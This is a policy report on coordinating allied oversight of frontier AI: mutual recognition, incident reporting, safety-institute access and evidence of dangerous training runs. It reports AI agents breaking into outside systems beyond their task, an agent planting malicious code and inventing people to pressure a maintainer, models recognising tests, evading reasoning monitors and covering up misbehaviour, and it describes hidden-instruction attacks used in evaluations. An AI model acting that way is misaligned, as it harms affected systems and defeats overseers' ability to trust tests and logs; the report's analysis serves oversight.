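Under mutual recognition, one state accepts another's safety approval in place of its own. Two governments first compare their rules and inspectors, then list the approvals that each will accept. A developer then goes through one examination at home and shows the result abroad. The importing state gives up its own examination, and the home state has to let foreigners see how its inspectors work. Either side can change its rules without a new treaty, so mutual recognition adapts faster than a common rulebook. But after every big change, the other side has to check whether the two regimes still match.

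Members of a coalition could do little to recognise each other's safety approvals today, because the US federal government issues none. California's SB 53 allows a limited kind of recognition within the United States. State officials may let a developer meet the law's incident-reporting duty by following an equivalent or stricter federal standard.

Aviation regulators have relied on each other in this way for decades. When Boeing designs an airliner, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) checks and certifies the design. Boeing then applies to the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which builds on the FAA's review rather than starting again. An FAA notice republished by HeliHub (2017) explains that the two regulators "validate" each other's work. EASA's *EU – USA Bilateral Agreement* describes several routes for this. For some products, an American approval is valid in Europe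 with no further technical review. For a new type of airliner, EASA issues its own certificate but concentrates on selected features, especially those that are new or critical to safety.

This saves a lot of work, and the reliance grew over time. In September 2017 the regulators signed a revision that allowed more approvals without technical involvement from the second regulator. It took effect about seven months before the first 737 MAX crash, but the regulators had approved the MAX under the previous version.

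### How the 737 MAX got through, and who stopped it

Boeing had equipped the 737 MAX with MCAS, software that could push the aircraft's nose down automatically. It relied on a single sensor that measured the angle of the oncoming air. If the sensor failed, the software could push the nose down repeatedly. Two MAX aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people.

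EASA's *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* (2021) attributes the original European validation's failure to catch the problem to MCAS being "not adequately highlighted" to EASA as a new or critical function. A regulator that examines only new and critical features depends on someone else to identify them. The FAA had let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work, so European passengers were relying indirectly on Boeing to check its own aircraft.

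Allies could inherit an AI mistake in the same way. Suppose American testers examine a model for hacking and biological weapons, and tell the Japanese institute that nothing else about it is new. The Japanese testers repeat a few of the hacking tests and approve the model. If the model has become much better at hiding its intentions, and the developer never mentioned this, two governments will have approved it without testing for that danger.

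After the second crash, on 10 March 2019, other countries used the power they had kept to ground the MAX themselves. China did so on 11 March. Singapore, Australia, Britain and the EU followed on 12 March, while the FAA's acting head said that its review had found "no systemic performance issues". Canada grounded the aircraft on 13 March, and the FAA did so a few hours later. The FAA said that new satellite data and evidence from the crash site had changed its assessment, so the foreign bans may not have caused its decision. But they protected passengers in those countries while the FAA was still deciding.

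All these regulators could have grounded the MAX after the first crash, but none did, so the system doesn't deserve full credit for correcting itself. In December 2018 an internal FAA analysis estimated that the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the problem. The public learned of this analysis a year later, at a congressional hearing. A government can't make much use of its power to refuse without the information the home regulator has.

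Europe became more independent afterwards. According to AirlineRatings' *European safety agency gives green light to 737 MAX*, EASA set its own conditions for the aircraft's return, including an independent review of the design. It investigated for more than 20 months and flew its own tests. It looked beyond MCAS and found that damage to a single bundle of wires could also push the nose down, so Boeing had to separate the wires. EASA cleared the MAX in January 2021, ten weeks after the FAA.

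EASA's director, Patrick Ky, told the European Parliament that the 2011 agreement with the United States had gradually reduced his agency's involvement in projects the FAA had approved. AIN's *EASA Clears Boeing 737 Max for Return to Service* (2021) reports that he promised EASA would judge American aircraft more independently. Europe kept the agreement but decided to check more of the work itself.

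Recognition should therefore save a coalition a lot of duplicated testing, as long as each ally can still examine a model itself and refuse it. But refusal would protect an ally less in AI than in aviation. When Singapore banned the MAX, the aircraft stopped carrying passengers over Singapore. If Singapore banned an American model, the developer could keep using it internally in California, and the model could still break into a computer in Singapore. A 20-month review would also be far too slow for AI, so an ally would need to be able to refuse a model provisionally within days and investigate afterwards.

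### Shared technical standards

Governments could keep their own laws and agree only on how to test models. Specialists from each country would choose a set of tests, settle details such as how long the model may work on a task and which tools it may use, and publish the results in one format. Each government would decide how to respond to a score. Suppose a model breaks into 30% of the networks in an agreed hacking test. One ally might prohibit release above 20%, another might allow up to 40% with safeguards, and a third might only ask the developer for an explanation.

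This method takes the least power from governments. Testing institutes would have to drop some of their favourite tests, and developers could no longer choose the tests that make their models look best. A small technical group could replace a test within weeks once models had learned to pass it. Formal standards bodies take much longer. The EU relied on them to fill in the details of its rules for high-risk AI systems, but they missed their deadline, and the Commission cited the missing standards as a reason for delaying the rules.

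The same measurements can still lead to opposite decisions, as in the hacking example. Using the same tests also makes allies more likely to miss the same risks, and developers may train their models, deliberately or not, to do well on those tests. If the leading labs set up their own standards body, as three of them plan to, governments might adopt its tests because nobody else has written any. Allies could reduce these problems by letting each institute add a few private tests to the common set, though the institutes would duplicate some work.

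### Following the strictest regime everywhere

Governments might not need to negotiate. If one large market has strict rules, a company may find it cheaper to make a single product that satisfies them than to make several versions. The legal scholar Anu Bradford called this the "Brussels effect", after the EU's influence on products sold elsewhere. Developers would bear the cost of the stricter rules. Other governments would not give up any powers by treaty, but their citizens would live under rules they had no vote on. Those rules could change as quickly as the strictest regulator could revise them.

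The method works best for requirements that a company can't easily meet in one market only. Few developers would pay for two versions of a huge training run, so if European law makes them test a model during training, Canadians benefit too. But a company can easily limit paperwork to one market, for example by sending the risk report to Brussels and nothing to Ottawa. Canada then gets the safer model without learning what went wrong during its development.

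Developers can also easily launch late in one market. The imaginary developer with $20 billion in annual revenue might earn a fifth of that in the EU. Delaying its worldwide launch by a month to meet a European requirement could lose it around $1.7 billion in sales, while delaying only in Europe would cost about $330 million. The developer would probably accept a cheap European rule everywhere but confine an expensive delay to Europe. In 2024 Meta went further and said it would withhold its next multimodal Llama models from the EU, citing the unpredictable regulatory environment.

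### The Medicare breach and a common reporting duty

Incident reporting is probably the easiest duty to align, since governments can ask to be told about accidents without agreeing on how to prevent them. An Australian case from 2026 shows what allies would need to agree on.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the breach from emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament. Early on 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards was researching medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a review covering billions of agent runs.

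OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September. It used an address meant for cybersecurity tips from the public, and nobody read the message for almost 36 hours. The Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute found out nine days after OpenAI sent it. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records or personal information, and the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, later described the direct implications as minor.

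| Delay | Length | What could have shortened it |
|---|---|---|
| Breach to OpenAI's internal record | Up to 54 days | Better monitoring of agents |
| Internal record to email | At least 29 days | A legal deadline |
| Email to the Prime Minister's office | 9 days | A staffed contact point |

A 72-hour deadline starting from the internal record would have required OpenAI to report by 15 August, but this would have shortened the 92-day delay by only 26 days. Even if a contact point had also passed reports on immediately, the Prime Minister's office would still have waited 57 days, because for most of the summer OpenAI apparently didn't know what its agent had done. A useful common duty would therefore have to require developers to monitor agents during internal use and to review the records within a set time.

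The definition of an incident matters as much as the deadline. The reporting duty would have to cover unreleased models and intrusions that injure nobody, or the Medicare breach might not count. It should also cover near misses, such as the agent's failed attempt on the health institute. Reports should go to the developer's home state and the state where the harm occurred, with copies to the coalition's other members. If OpenAI had detected and reported the breach within two weeks, its partners would have known before the Hugging Face attack in July that its agents could break into outside systems.

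A similar failure occurred in Germany. OpenAI did not disclose that a swarm of its agents had hijacked a German wiki site earlier in the year, and it confirmed the incident only after Reuters published the story (Nolan, 2026). Unnamed employees said they had known for weeks. The public found out late both in Germany, which already had the AI Act, and in Australia, which had no frontier AI law.

Strict reporting rules could make a company less willing to search its own records, since it can't report what it never finds. Australia's government seems aware of this. It ordered a rapid review after the OpenAI Medicare breach and accepted all 18 recommendations in November. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes one recommendation that the government consider mandatory, "time-bound" reporting of incidents, including misaligned behaviour. Under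 another, developers who promptly report incidents and near misses could receive legal protection. Under a third, it could become a crime for a company to take no reasonable steps to prevent its model from causing harm. A lab could cite a thorough search of its records as part of its defence, so both the penalty and the protection could encourage companies to search.

The Australian government also plans a dedicated AI safety regulator, which could penalise companies that fail to notify it rapidly or refuse independent checks, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). It intends to introduce the legislation in 2027. Australia could add another form and deadline to those of the EU, California and New York, or it could draft its law with them and give other allies a model. It would be much easier to choose a common form now than to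 change several laws later.

### Proposals for aligning the rules

Belfield's 2024 proposal, posted online in 2025, is still one of the most ambitious. Each state would keep its own frontier AI law, and an International AI Agency would harmonise these laws and check that states enforced them. A second agreement would bar states without an approved regime from importing the most advanced chips. This would give the agency a penalty that the Basel Committee lacks. Belfield thinks it could work because many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies, whereas each item on the nuclear suppliers' control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

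The threat would work well against a small importer but poorly against the United States, whose companies design most of the chips. Taiwan and the Netherlands could in principle refuse to supply American firms, but they would greatly harm themselves by doing so. Belfield also expects institutions of this kind to take years or decades to build.

Stanciuc reports that the 21-country statement of September 2026 asked for common standards and for every region to have access to trusted evaluation. Such access would matter for recognition, because a country that can't test models has to accept someone else's approval even if it doesn't trust that approval.

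Other proposals are closer to shared technical standards. In February 2025 the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, published a common framework for reporting AI incidents and launched a voluntary questionnaire on how developers follow the G7's code of conduct for advanced AI. The Paris Call's common format for test results and Amodei's proposal for loose coordination of national rules are similarly modest. Governments are likely to start with these ideas because they would give up little power, but a common form would not make reluctant developers fill it in.

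### A common minimum or a common maximum?

Whichever method they choose, allies have to decide whether a member may be stricter than the common rule. Members may add requirements to a common minimum but not to a common maximum, which lets a model that satisfies the rule go on sale in every member country. The FRONTIER Act would have imposed something close to a maximum on American states for certain safety duties.

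One argument for a maximum is speed. If six allies each spent four weeks examining a model, one after another, the developer would wait 24 weeks, which might use up the coalition's whole lead. Allies could avoid most of that delay by testing at the same time, but the developer would still have to satisfy six sets of demands. A maximum also prevents a government from using a safety rule to protect its national champion. The United States might accept stricter common rules if it knew that Brussels could not add to them later.

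Supporters of a minimum can point to the 737 MAX, since regulators who had given up the right to act alone would have had to wait for the FAA to ground it. A minimum also lets one member try out a new requirement before the rest adopt it. Under a maximum, every member has to wait until enough governments agree that the old rule is inadequate, and they may not agree until after an accident. That delay is a serious weakness when nobody knows what the next generation of models will be able to do. A maximum that expired after 18 months would be less dangerous, although companies would lobby hard to renew it.

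Allies could agree on one incident form, one set of deadlines and one core set of tests, and forbid members to demand duplicates, because the case for uniformity is strongest for paperwork. National discretion is easiest to justify in deciding how much danger to accept, so they could set minimum precautions and let any member demand more.

EU product law shows one way to limit abuse of that freedom. A national authority can take a dangerous product off its market even if the product carries the required safety mark, but it has to notify the other members and give its reasons. If another government objects, the Commission decides whether the ban was justified. A coalition could give a member that bans a model two weeks to present its evidence, and end the ban if the member had none. Two weeks would be enough only for a government that already had its own testers and access to the model.

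## What can allied AI safety institutes find out, and who controls their access?

Most of the leading allies have AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models, but few of these institutes are guaranteed access to the models. They mostly depend on developers' consent, and because the leading developers are American, they also depend on Washington's. In September 2026, a White House request was enough to keep new models from Britain's institute, one of the best funded in the world.

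### The network of institutes

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes began in November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Before the network first met, Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024) urged its members in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* to seek consensus on safety practices, above all on companies' frameworks for handling dangerous capabilities.

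The members chose to concentrate on measurement. In December 2025 they renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science and made Britain its coordinator, according to the British government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* (2025). The American member had already dropped "safety" from its name when the Trump administration turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and gave more weight to national security and American competitiveness, according to Wählisch's *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* (2026). NIST (2026), the standards agency that houses CAISI, promised that the centre would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network.

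NAAIMES members completed their first best-practice document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), around their July 2026 meeting in Seoul, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). It helps outside evaluators run existing tests that a computer can grade. It recommends defining what is being measured, avoiding tests so easy that every leading model scores near the top, and checking a sample of the automatic grades against human judgement.

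It leaves out tests of AI agents, attempts to break a model's safeguards, and tests of how a model tends to behave. OpenAI's containment failures in 2026 involved agents doing things nobody had asked for, and twenty months after its founding, the network had no agreed guidance on testing for such behavior. Automated tests are still a sensible place to start, since new evaluators will probably run them first, and members plan to work on agents next.

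### How a joint test works

The network has published three joint exercises: a pilot in November 2024, a test in ten languages in February 2025, and a test of AI agents in July 2025. The language exercise and half of the agent exercise followed roughly the same steps:

1. The institutes choose some risks and collect tasks from public test sets.
2. They translate the tasks from English, and native speakers check the translations.
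3. The lead institute runs the models on its own platform and records what they do.
4. Another AI model, called the judge, grades each response.
5. Staff at the participating institutes grade the same responses in the languages they know, and everyone compares the grades.

When a person and the AI judge disagree, the person's grade counts. The exercises therefore measured both how safely the models behaved and how far a government could trust an AI to do the grading.

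### What changed with the language

In *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2, which anyone can download. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts about privacy, violent crime, other crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards. On average, human graders found 85% of one model's responses acceptable and 74% of the other's.

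Safeguards were usually a little weaker outside English, but on average every language stayed within about 10 to 15% of the English result. Gaps were larger in some categories. On jailbreaking, at least one of the models gave acceptable responses only about half the time in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili. On privacy, however, English scored below the best of the other languages, by about 8% for one model and 14% for the other.

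The judge was less reliable in some languages than in others. Its grades differed from the human graders' on 19% of the Japanese responses and 15% of the Telugu ones. The most common disagreement was over responses that opened with a warning and then gave harmful information anyway, which the judge passed because of the warning. A government that relied on automatic grading could approve a model that its citizens would find unsafe.

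Agents did worse. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested two models on 156 tasks in each of nine languages, with simulated tools such as email and banking. In some tasks, the user asked for help with fraud. In others, the request was harmless, but a file or web page contained hidden instructions to steal data or send money.

| | Language exercise | Agent exercise (fraud and data leaks) |
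|---|---|---|
| Languages | 10 | 9 |
| Average safe result, stronger model | 85% | 46% |
| Average safe result, weaker model | 74% | 23% |
| Range across languages, stronger model | Above 80% in every language | 33% to 57% |
| Judge's disagreement with people | Up to 19% | 15% to 41%, depending on judge and language |

The two columns are not strictly comparable, because the models and tasks differed. The agents' scores also combine danger with incompetence, because an agent failed if it refused a harmless task, and sometimes if it couldn't use its tools. In English, agents failed to carry out about 30% of the harmless tasks.

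A model can also look safe because it is incompetent. The Canadian team found that one model leaked sensitive information less often in Farsi than in English. They attributed this to the model being worse at following the hidden Farsi instructions, and expected it to become less safe as its Farsi improved. An ally that tested only today's model in its own language could be wrongly reassured by a good score.

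### What changed with the method

In the other half of the agent exercise, Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office tested how much hacking test results depend on how testers run the tests. They gave two open models 119 puzzles from two public sets, with ten attempts at each. They then varied one setting at a time, such as the instructions, the tools, or the randomness of the model's answers.

Most of these changes made little difference. More randomness hurt one model but not the other, and doubling the text a model could process before the test cut it off hardly helped. The choice of puzzles mattered most. One model solved more than half of the easier set with a modest budget, while both barely reached 5% on the harder set with a slightly larger one. A minister told only that "the model solved half the hacking tasks" would learn little about its ability without knowing how hard the tasks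 were.

Luck also affected the results. On the easier set, one model solved 45 of the 79 puzzles on some attempts but not others, and the other model did so with 39. A tester who tried each puzzle once would therefore get an unreliable answer on about half of them. This is dangerous for a safety test because an attacker can keep trying until something works.

The testers searched the failed attempts and found signs of faults in their test environment in 40% of one model's and 13% of the other's. One puzzle gave the wrong name for a file, which directly caused four of the ten attempts at it to fail. A more capable model might have found a way around these faults, but they could still have made both models look less dangerous than they were.

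Seah and colleagues also found agents that seemed to realise they were in a simulation, a problem that gets much harder with more capable models. The institutes said they were studying methods more than models, and they succeeded at that. But the language exercise and the hacking tests used open models, which anyone can test without the developer's permission. Neither could show whether allies would get access to an unreleased American model early enough for it to be useful.

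### Who ran the models

A country can take part in a joint test without running a model. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) reviewed the published record of each member's role and found that in every exercise, the institutes in charge also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks for the agent exercise, but Singapore ran them and supplied the scoring tools. The United States did not take part in that exercise.

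Money does not fully explain the division, since Canada has no recorded model runs either. The documents don't show whether Canada and Kenya wanted a larger role. But both would have had trouble repeating a test whose result they doubted, at least with the access the exercises gave them. The judge performed worst in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, and the Kenyan staff best placed to notice its errors in Kiswahili did not control it.

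Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant get direct access to the models, lead part of the exercise, and have the right to publish. These conditions would matter even more in a coalition. If American officials ran every test and sent their allies the results, the allies could check the calculations but not whether the testers had left something out.

### What each institute can demand

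The most experienced government testers have the least legal power. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits the UK's AI Security Institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before models' release, but notes that the institute cannot compel a company to share a model. Giving it that power would take legislation.

| Body | Power over developers | Money and staff (2024–25 figures) |
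|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | None; companies cooperate voluntarily | About £66 million a year; more than 100 technical staff |
| US CAISI | None of its own; voluntary agreements with companies | Up to $10 million from Congress for its first year; a small team inside NIST |
| EU AI Office | Can demand documents and access to a model, and order changes; the Commission can fine | About €46.5 million to start; more than 125 staff, many of them working on other parts of the AI Act |
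| Germany's planned institute | Undecided | Undecided |

The AI Office can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it, and can ask for access to the source code if necessary. But this power, like the Act's duties, hardly applies to models that a developer keeps off the European market.

CAISI, by contrast, has little money and no power to compel anyone, but it belongs to the Commerce Department, which also controls exports. A developer that ignored CAISI would offend a department that could restrict its sales abroad.

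Voluntary access also affects what testers feel free to say. Wählisch argues that an institute that criticises a company too forcefully may lose the company's cooperation, while the company can mention the government's tests in its own reports without revealing the results. The British institute can warn a developer about a dangerous capability, but can't make it improve its safeguards or delay the release.

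Germany has a chance to avoid this. Its National Security Council decided in June 2026 to create an institute, and by September four cities were competing to host it. Bitkom, the digital industry association, wanted it to study only severe threats from frontier models and stay out of regulation. Researchers at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence wanted it to cover privacy, employment and healthcare as well. Wählisch thinks it matters more which authority would have to act when the institute found a serious risk. Since Germany is in the EU, the simplest answer may be to send the evidence to the AI Office, which already has the power to act.

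### June: a licence to use a model

The US government first cut off foreign access to a frontier model on 12 June 2026. In a letter, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to Mythos 5 or Fable 5, its most advanced models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the order applied worldwide and covered Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone. A US official confirmed the letter to reporters, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

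Lutnick warned in his letter that military intelligence officers in countries such as China and Russia might exploit the models, according to a Reuters report cited by Kim (2026) in *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse*. Another American company had told officials that researchers could get around the safeguards and reach the models' full hacking abilities. These concerns were serious, but they hardly explain why the order treated British government testers the same way as Russian intelligence officers.

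The order also went further than earlier export rules. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule controlling exports of model weights, which the Trump administration declined to enforce. A rule on weights stops a developer from sending a copy of the model abroad, but a foreign tester can still send questions to a model in an American data centre. The June order covered those questions too. Mayer Brown notes that the Commerce Department told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. A bill in Congress would give the department clear authority over remote access, which suggests it may not already have had that authority. One of Anthropic's customers sued to overturn the order.

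On 26 June the department exempted certain "trusted partners" and their foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, in a letter quoted in Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* (2026). On 30 June, after 18 days, it withdrew the controls on both models, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

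### July to October: requests instead of orders

Officials kept some of the same control by informal means. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) relays a CNBC report of 17 July that the administration was choosing which organisations could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Each company ran a programme giving partners early access for cyber defence, and had previously picked the partners itself. The White House called the arrangement voluntary, but CNBC's two unnamed sources said officials dictated the choice.

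In September the British institute lost its early access. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 only to a group of American organisations and did not give it to the institute. On 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) calls the loss of access to these three models the institute's second setback in a month.

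Politico revealed the reason on 24 September. The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies to keep new models from the British institute until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that a British official confirmed the story the next day. Anthropic said it was working with the US government to widen access, including to international partners.

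A senior American official said the White House wanted to make sure US systems were secure before companies shared the models. The official defended the request, saying "they're American companies and this has been our policy with every new frontier model". The request makes some sense, because if a model can find unknown flaws in American hospitals or power stations, officials need time to repair them before more people can use the model.

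But this argument supports letting American testers start early much more than it supports making the British wait. Britain is a close intelligence partner, and its testers could have helped find the flaws. Allies also couldn't check whether the policy covered every new model, because the administration has not published its framework.

The British government was restrained in public. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that it had no access to Anthropic's model. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) cites an 11 October Telegraph report that Washington had reversed its position and that American developers could again give Britain early access. The change allowed companies to share their models but did not require them to. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) reports that Britain was preparing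 to push for tougher AI security measures and international regulation.

### How much damage can a short suspension do?

Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the suspension at 17 days, the time between the two newspaper reports. The institute was already without Mythos 5.1 when the first report appeared, so the gap in access was probably longer.

Seventeen days is a long time for a frontier developer, even if it is short for a diplomatic dispute. Anthropic alone released two important models in September. Once a model is on sale, the institute can use it as any customer can, but customers can't ask the developer to switch off the safeguards, and any problems the institute finds can no longer be fixed before launch.

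Testing one after the other can also leave the second institute too little time. Suppose a developer finishes a model 35 days before launch, and the American and British testers each need 20 days. If they work at the same time, both finish 15 days before launch. If the British have to wait for the full 30 days that the June executive order allows for American review, they have only five days left, and the developer must either delay the launch or go ahead without their results.

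Washington's method is more worrying than the length of the gap. In June it used a legal order, which a customer could challenge in court and which led Anthropic to switch off two models for all its customers. In September it only had to ask Anthropic to withhold its model, and the British institute had no right it could enforce against the company or the US government. The leading member of a coalition could make the same kind of request whenever an ally's tests threatened to delay an important model, and give security as the reason.

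A more hopeful reading is that Washington gave way quickly both times. Britain or the companies may have persuaded it, or American officials may have finished their review. Nobody has published an explanation, so other allies can't tell whether the same approach would work for them. Canada or Japan might find it harder, since their institutes have less experience to offer.

### Rights, guarantees and shared teams

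Britain could pass a law requiring developers to give its institute early access to any frontier model they want to sell there. The institute would then no longer depend on companies' goodwill, and the law would work well for Google DeepMind, which is based in London. But the British economy is only about 3% of the world's, so an American developer might prefer to launch late in Britain. If Washington issued another order like the one in June, the developer would have to break one country's law or stay out of the British market. The law would also not cover a model that the developer never offered in Britain, a limit that the EU's AI Act already has.

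Only an agreement with the United States could protect allied institutes' access from an American order. Washington could promise that the institutes would get each model at the same time as CAISI, and exempt their staff from export licences in advance. The June exemption for trusted partners suggests that this is practical, since the Commerce Department named organisations and included their foreign employees. The agreement could still allow an emergency suspension of up to a week, with written reasons required.

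Such a promise would bind the government but leave companies free to refuse, so companies would also need a duty to share. The allies would have few ways to enforce the promise. Still, an official who wanted to suspend an ally's access would have to break a written commitment, which is harder than ending an informal arrangement.

Joint testing teams would address the security argument most directly. British, Japanese and Canadian specialists could work beside CAISI's staff in a secure American facility, so the model would never leave the country and nobody would have to wait. Each team would need the right to run its own tests, as Adan and colleagues recommend, and to report to its own government without American approval. Otherwise the visiting specialists would only be contributing ideas to a test that somebody else controlled, much as Kenya did in the agent exercise.

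The teams would need strict rules of their own. Wählisch recounts that in July 2026 an agent under test at the British institute tried to insert malicious code into a real software project and invented people to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute had given the agent internet access and was not actively watching it. The institute found and disclosed the incident itself, but Washington could fairly ask for better controls before it lets several countries' testers work with its most dangerous models.

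A shared facility would still be on American soil, and the United States could close it during a dispute, so joint teams would work best under an agreement that guaranteed access. The United States would give up a power it used twice in less than four months, so the allies would probably have to offer something in return. Britain has more to offer than most, because evaluators in several countries, including the United States, already use Inspect, the testing software its institute built.

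## How would overseers know that a training run is dangerous?

An overseer can't tell whether a model is dangerous just by having access to it. Nobody can yet reliably read a model's intentions from its weights, so testers must infer them from what the model can do, how it behaves in trials and what it has already done. Someone must then turn those findings into an argument that a minister or chief executive can act on, often while the run continues.

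### Capability tests

A capability test measures whether a model can do something dangerous, such as break into a network. Success is strong evidence that the model has the capability, but failure may only mean that the testers gave it poor tools. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, has pointed out that better surrounding software could let a weaker model outperform a stronger one, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). An overseer should therefore treat a test score as a lower bound on what the model can do.

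Testers also have to decide when to test. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes a hypothetical project run by the US government. Its technical teams would report to the project's leaders at regular intervals, whenever effective compute (training computation adjusted for better algorithms) rose by a set amount, and whenever a model showed a capability on an agreed list.

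In 2025, OpenAI's policy called for tests at every doubling of effective compute, Anthropic's at every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's at every sixfold increase. Over a hundredfold increase, those rules would require six, three and two rounds of tests respectively. A model can change a great deal between rounds, so Hastings-Woodhouse wants reports to start well before a model reaches the level that would stop the project.

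### Alignment tests and models that recognise them

An alignment test gives a model the chance to deceive its users, sabotage their work or exceed its instructions, and records what it does. Rare misbehaviour is hard to catch this way. If a model behaves well in 10,000 independent tests, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, at 95% confidence. Over a billion runs, that rate would produce about 300,000 failures.

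Training can also improve alignment test results without making the model better aligned. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) warns that outsiders can hardly tell whether a company has simply taught its models to game the alignment benchmarks.

Newer models also recognise tests more often. In November 2026, OpenAI reported more signs of this in the system card for GPT-6.2 Astra (a system card is the safety document released with a new model). The model was also better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card*.

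The UK AI Security Institute saw something similar when it replayed the July test in which an agent had attacked a real software project. Its *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that newer Claude models attacked less often but more often said they were in a test. They may have become better behaved, or they may only have become better at recognizing a test.

A rule that stops a run when test results look bad can fail if the model recognises tests. Suppose a coalition stops a run if the model attempts sabotage in more than 1% of tests. A model that always behaves well when it recognises a test would pass if it recognised at least 99% of them, even if it attempted sabotage in all the others.

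| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage rate when it believes the situation is real | 2% | 4% |
| Share of tests it recognises | 20% | 80% |
| Sabotage rate the testers measure | 1.6% | 0.8% |
| Result under the rule | Stop | Continue |

The newer model is twice as dangerous but passes. If the testers knew that it had recognised 80% of the tests, they could divide 0.8% by the remaining 20% to recover the true rate of 4%. But they know this only when the model's answers or reasoning show it. A coalition could treat frequent recognition as a reason to withhold approval, but developers would then be tempted to train models not to mention that they recognise a test.

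### Incident logs

Logs record what a model did in ordinary use, when it had less reason to suspect a test. They are the best evidence of how it really behaves, but they exist only where the developer is monitoring it. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, found that OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when their three-week exercise began. OpenAI has since extended monitoring to every such run for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. According to METR's *Updates*, the group had found new weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring in March.

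In October, METR also warned that AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of their own misbehaviour, and urged developers to protect their monitoring tools as carefully as other critical security systems. At minimum, a model should be unable to edit its own logs. Monitoring on this scale adds about 20% to computing costs during development, according to eWeek, which gives a lab in a hurry a reason to cut back on it.

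### Safety cases

A safety case combines this evidence into an argument for one decision, such as letting staff use a new model. The developer might argue that the model can't cause a catastrophe, that monitors would catch it if it tried, or that it wouldn't try. As models improve, the first argument stops working, and the developer has to rely more on monitoring and alignment tests.

Setting the argument out in steps lets a reviewer look for the weakest one. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report this way, and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its model. METR thought the survey revealed little about overall risk because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions. METR could publish its judgment but could not make Anthropic change anything.

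Cotra, who works at METR, worries that demands to verify companies' safety claims come too early. She thinks the current claims are too vague to prove or disprove, and that outsiders should first produce much more evidence about loss of control. If she is right, a coalition that demanded full safety cases now would get documents that were well organised but based on guesswork, though it could still learn from their gaps, as METR did.

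### Embedded evaluators

Until recently, outside testers often saw only the finished model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model, which testers cannot learn by questioning the model. OpenAI's own assessments had a similar limit, because the process in its *Frontier Governance Framework* applies to released models and only in some cases to internal ones.

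In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees desks, company equipment and access to internal tools similar to what its own risk assessment teams have. METR can publish its findings, and Anthropic can't veto its conclusions. But Anthropic can require redactions within categories agreed in advance, and it decides what falls into them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) adds that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they examine.

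Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. The comparison makes the arrangement look stronger than it is, because a bank examiner works for the government and can use its legal powers, while METR's staff are there by invitation.

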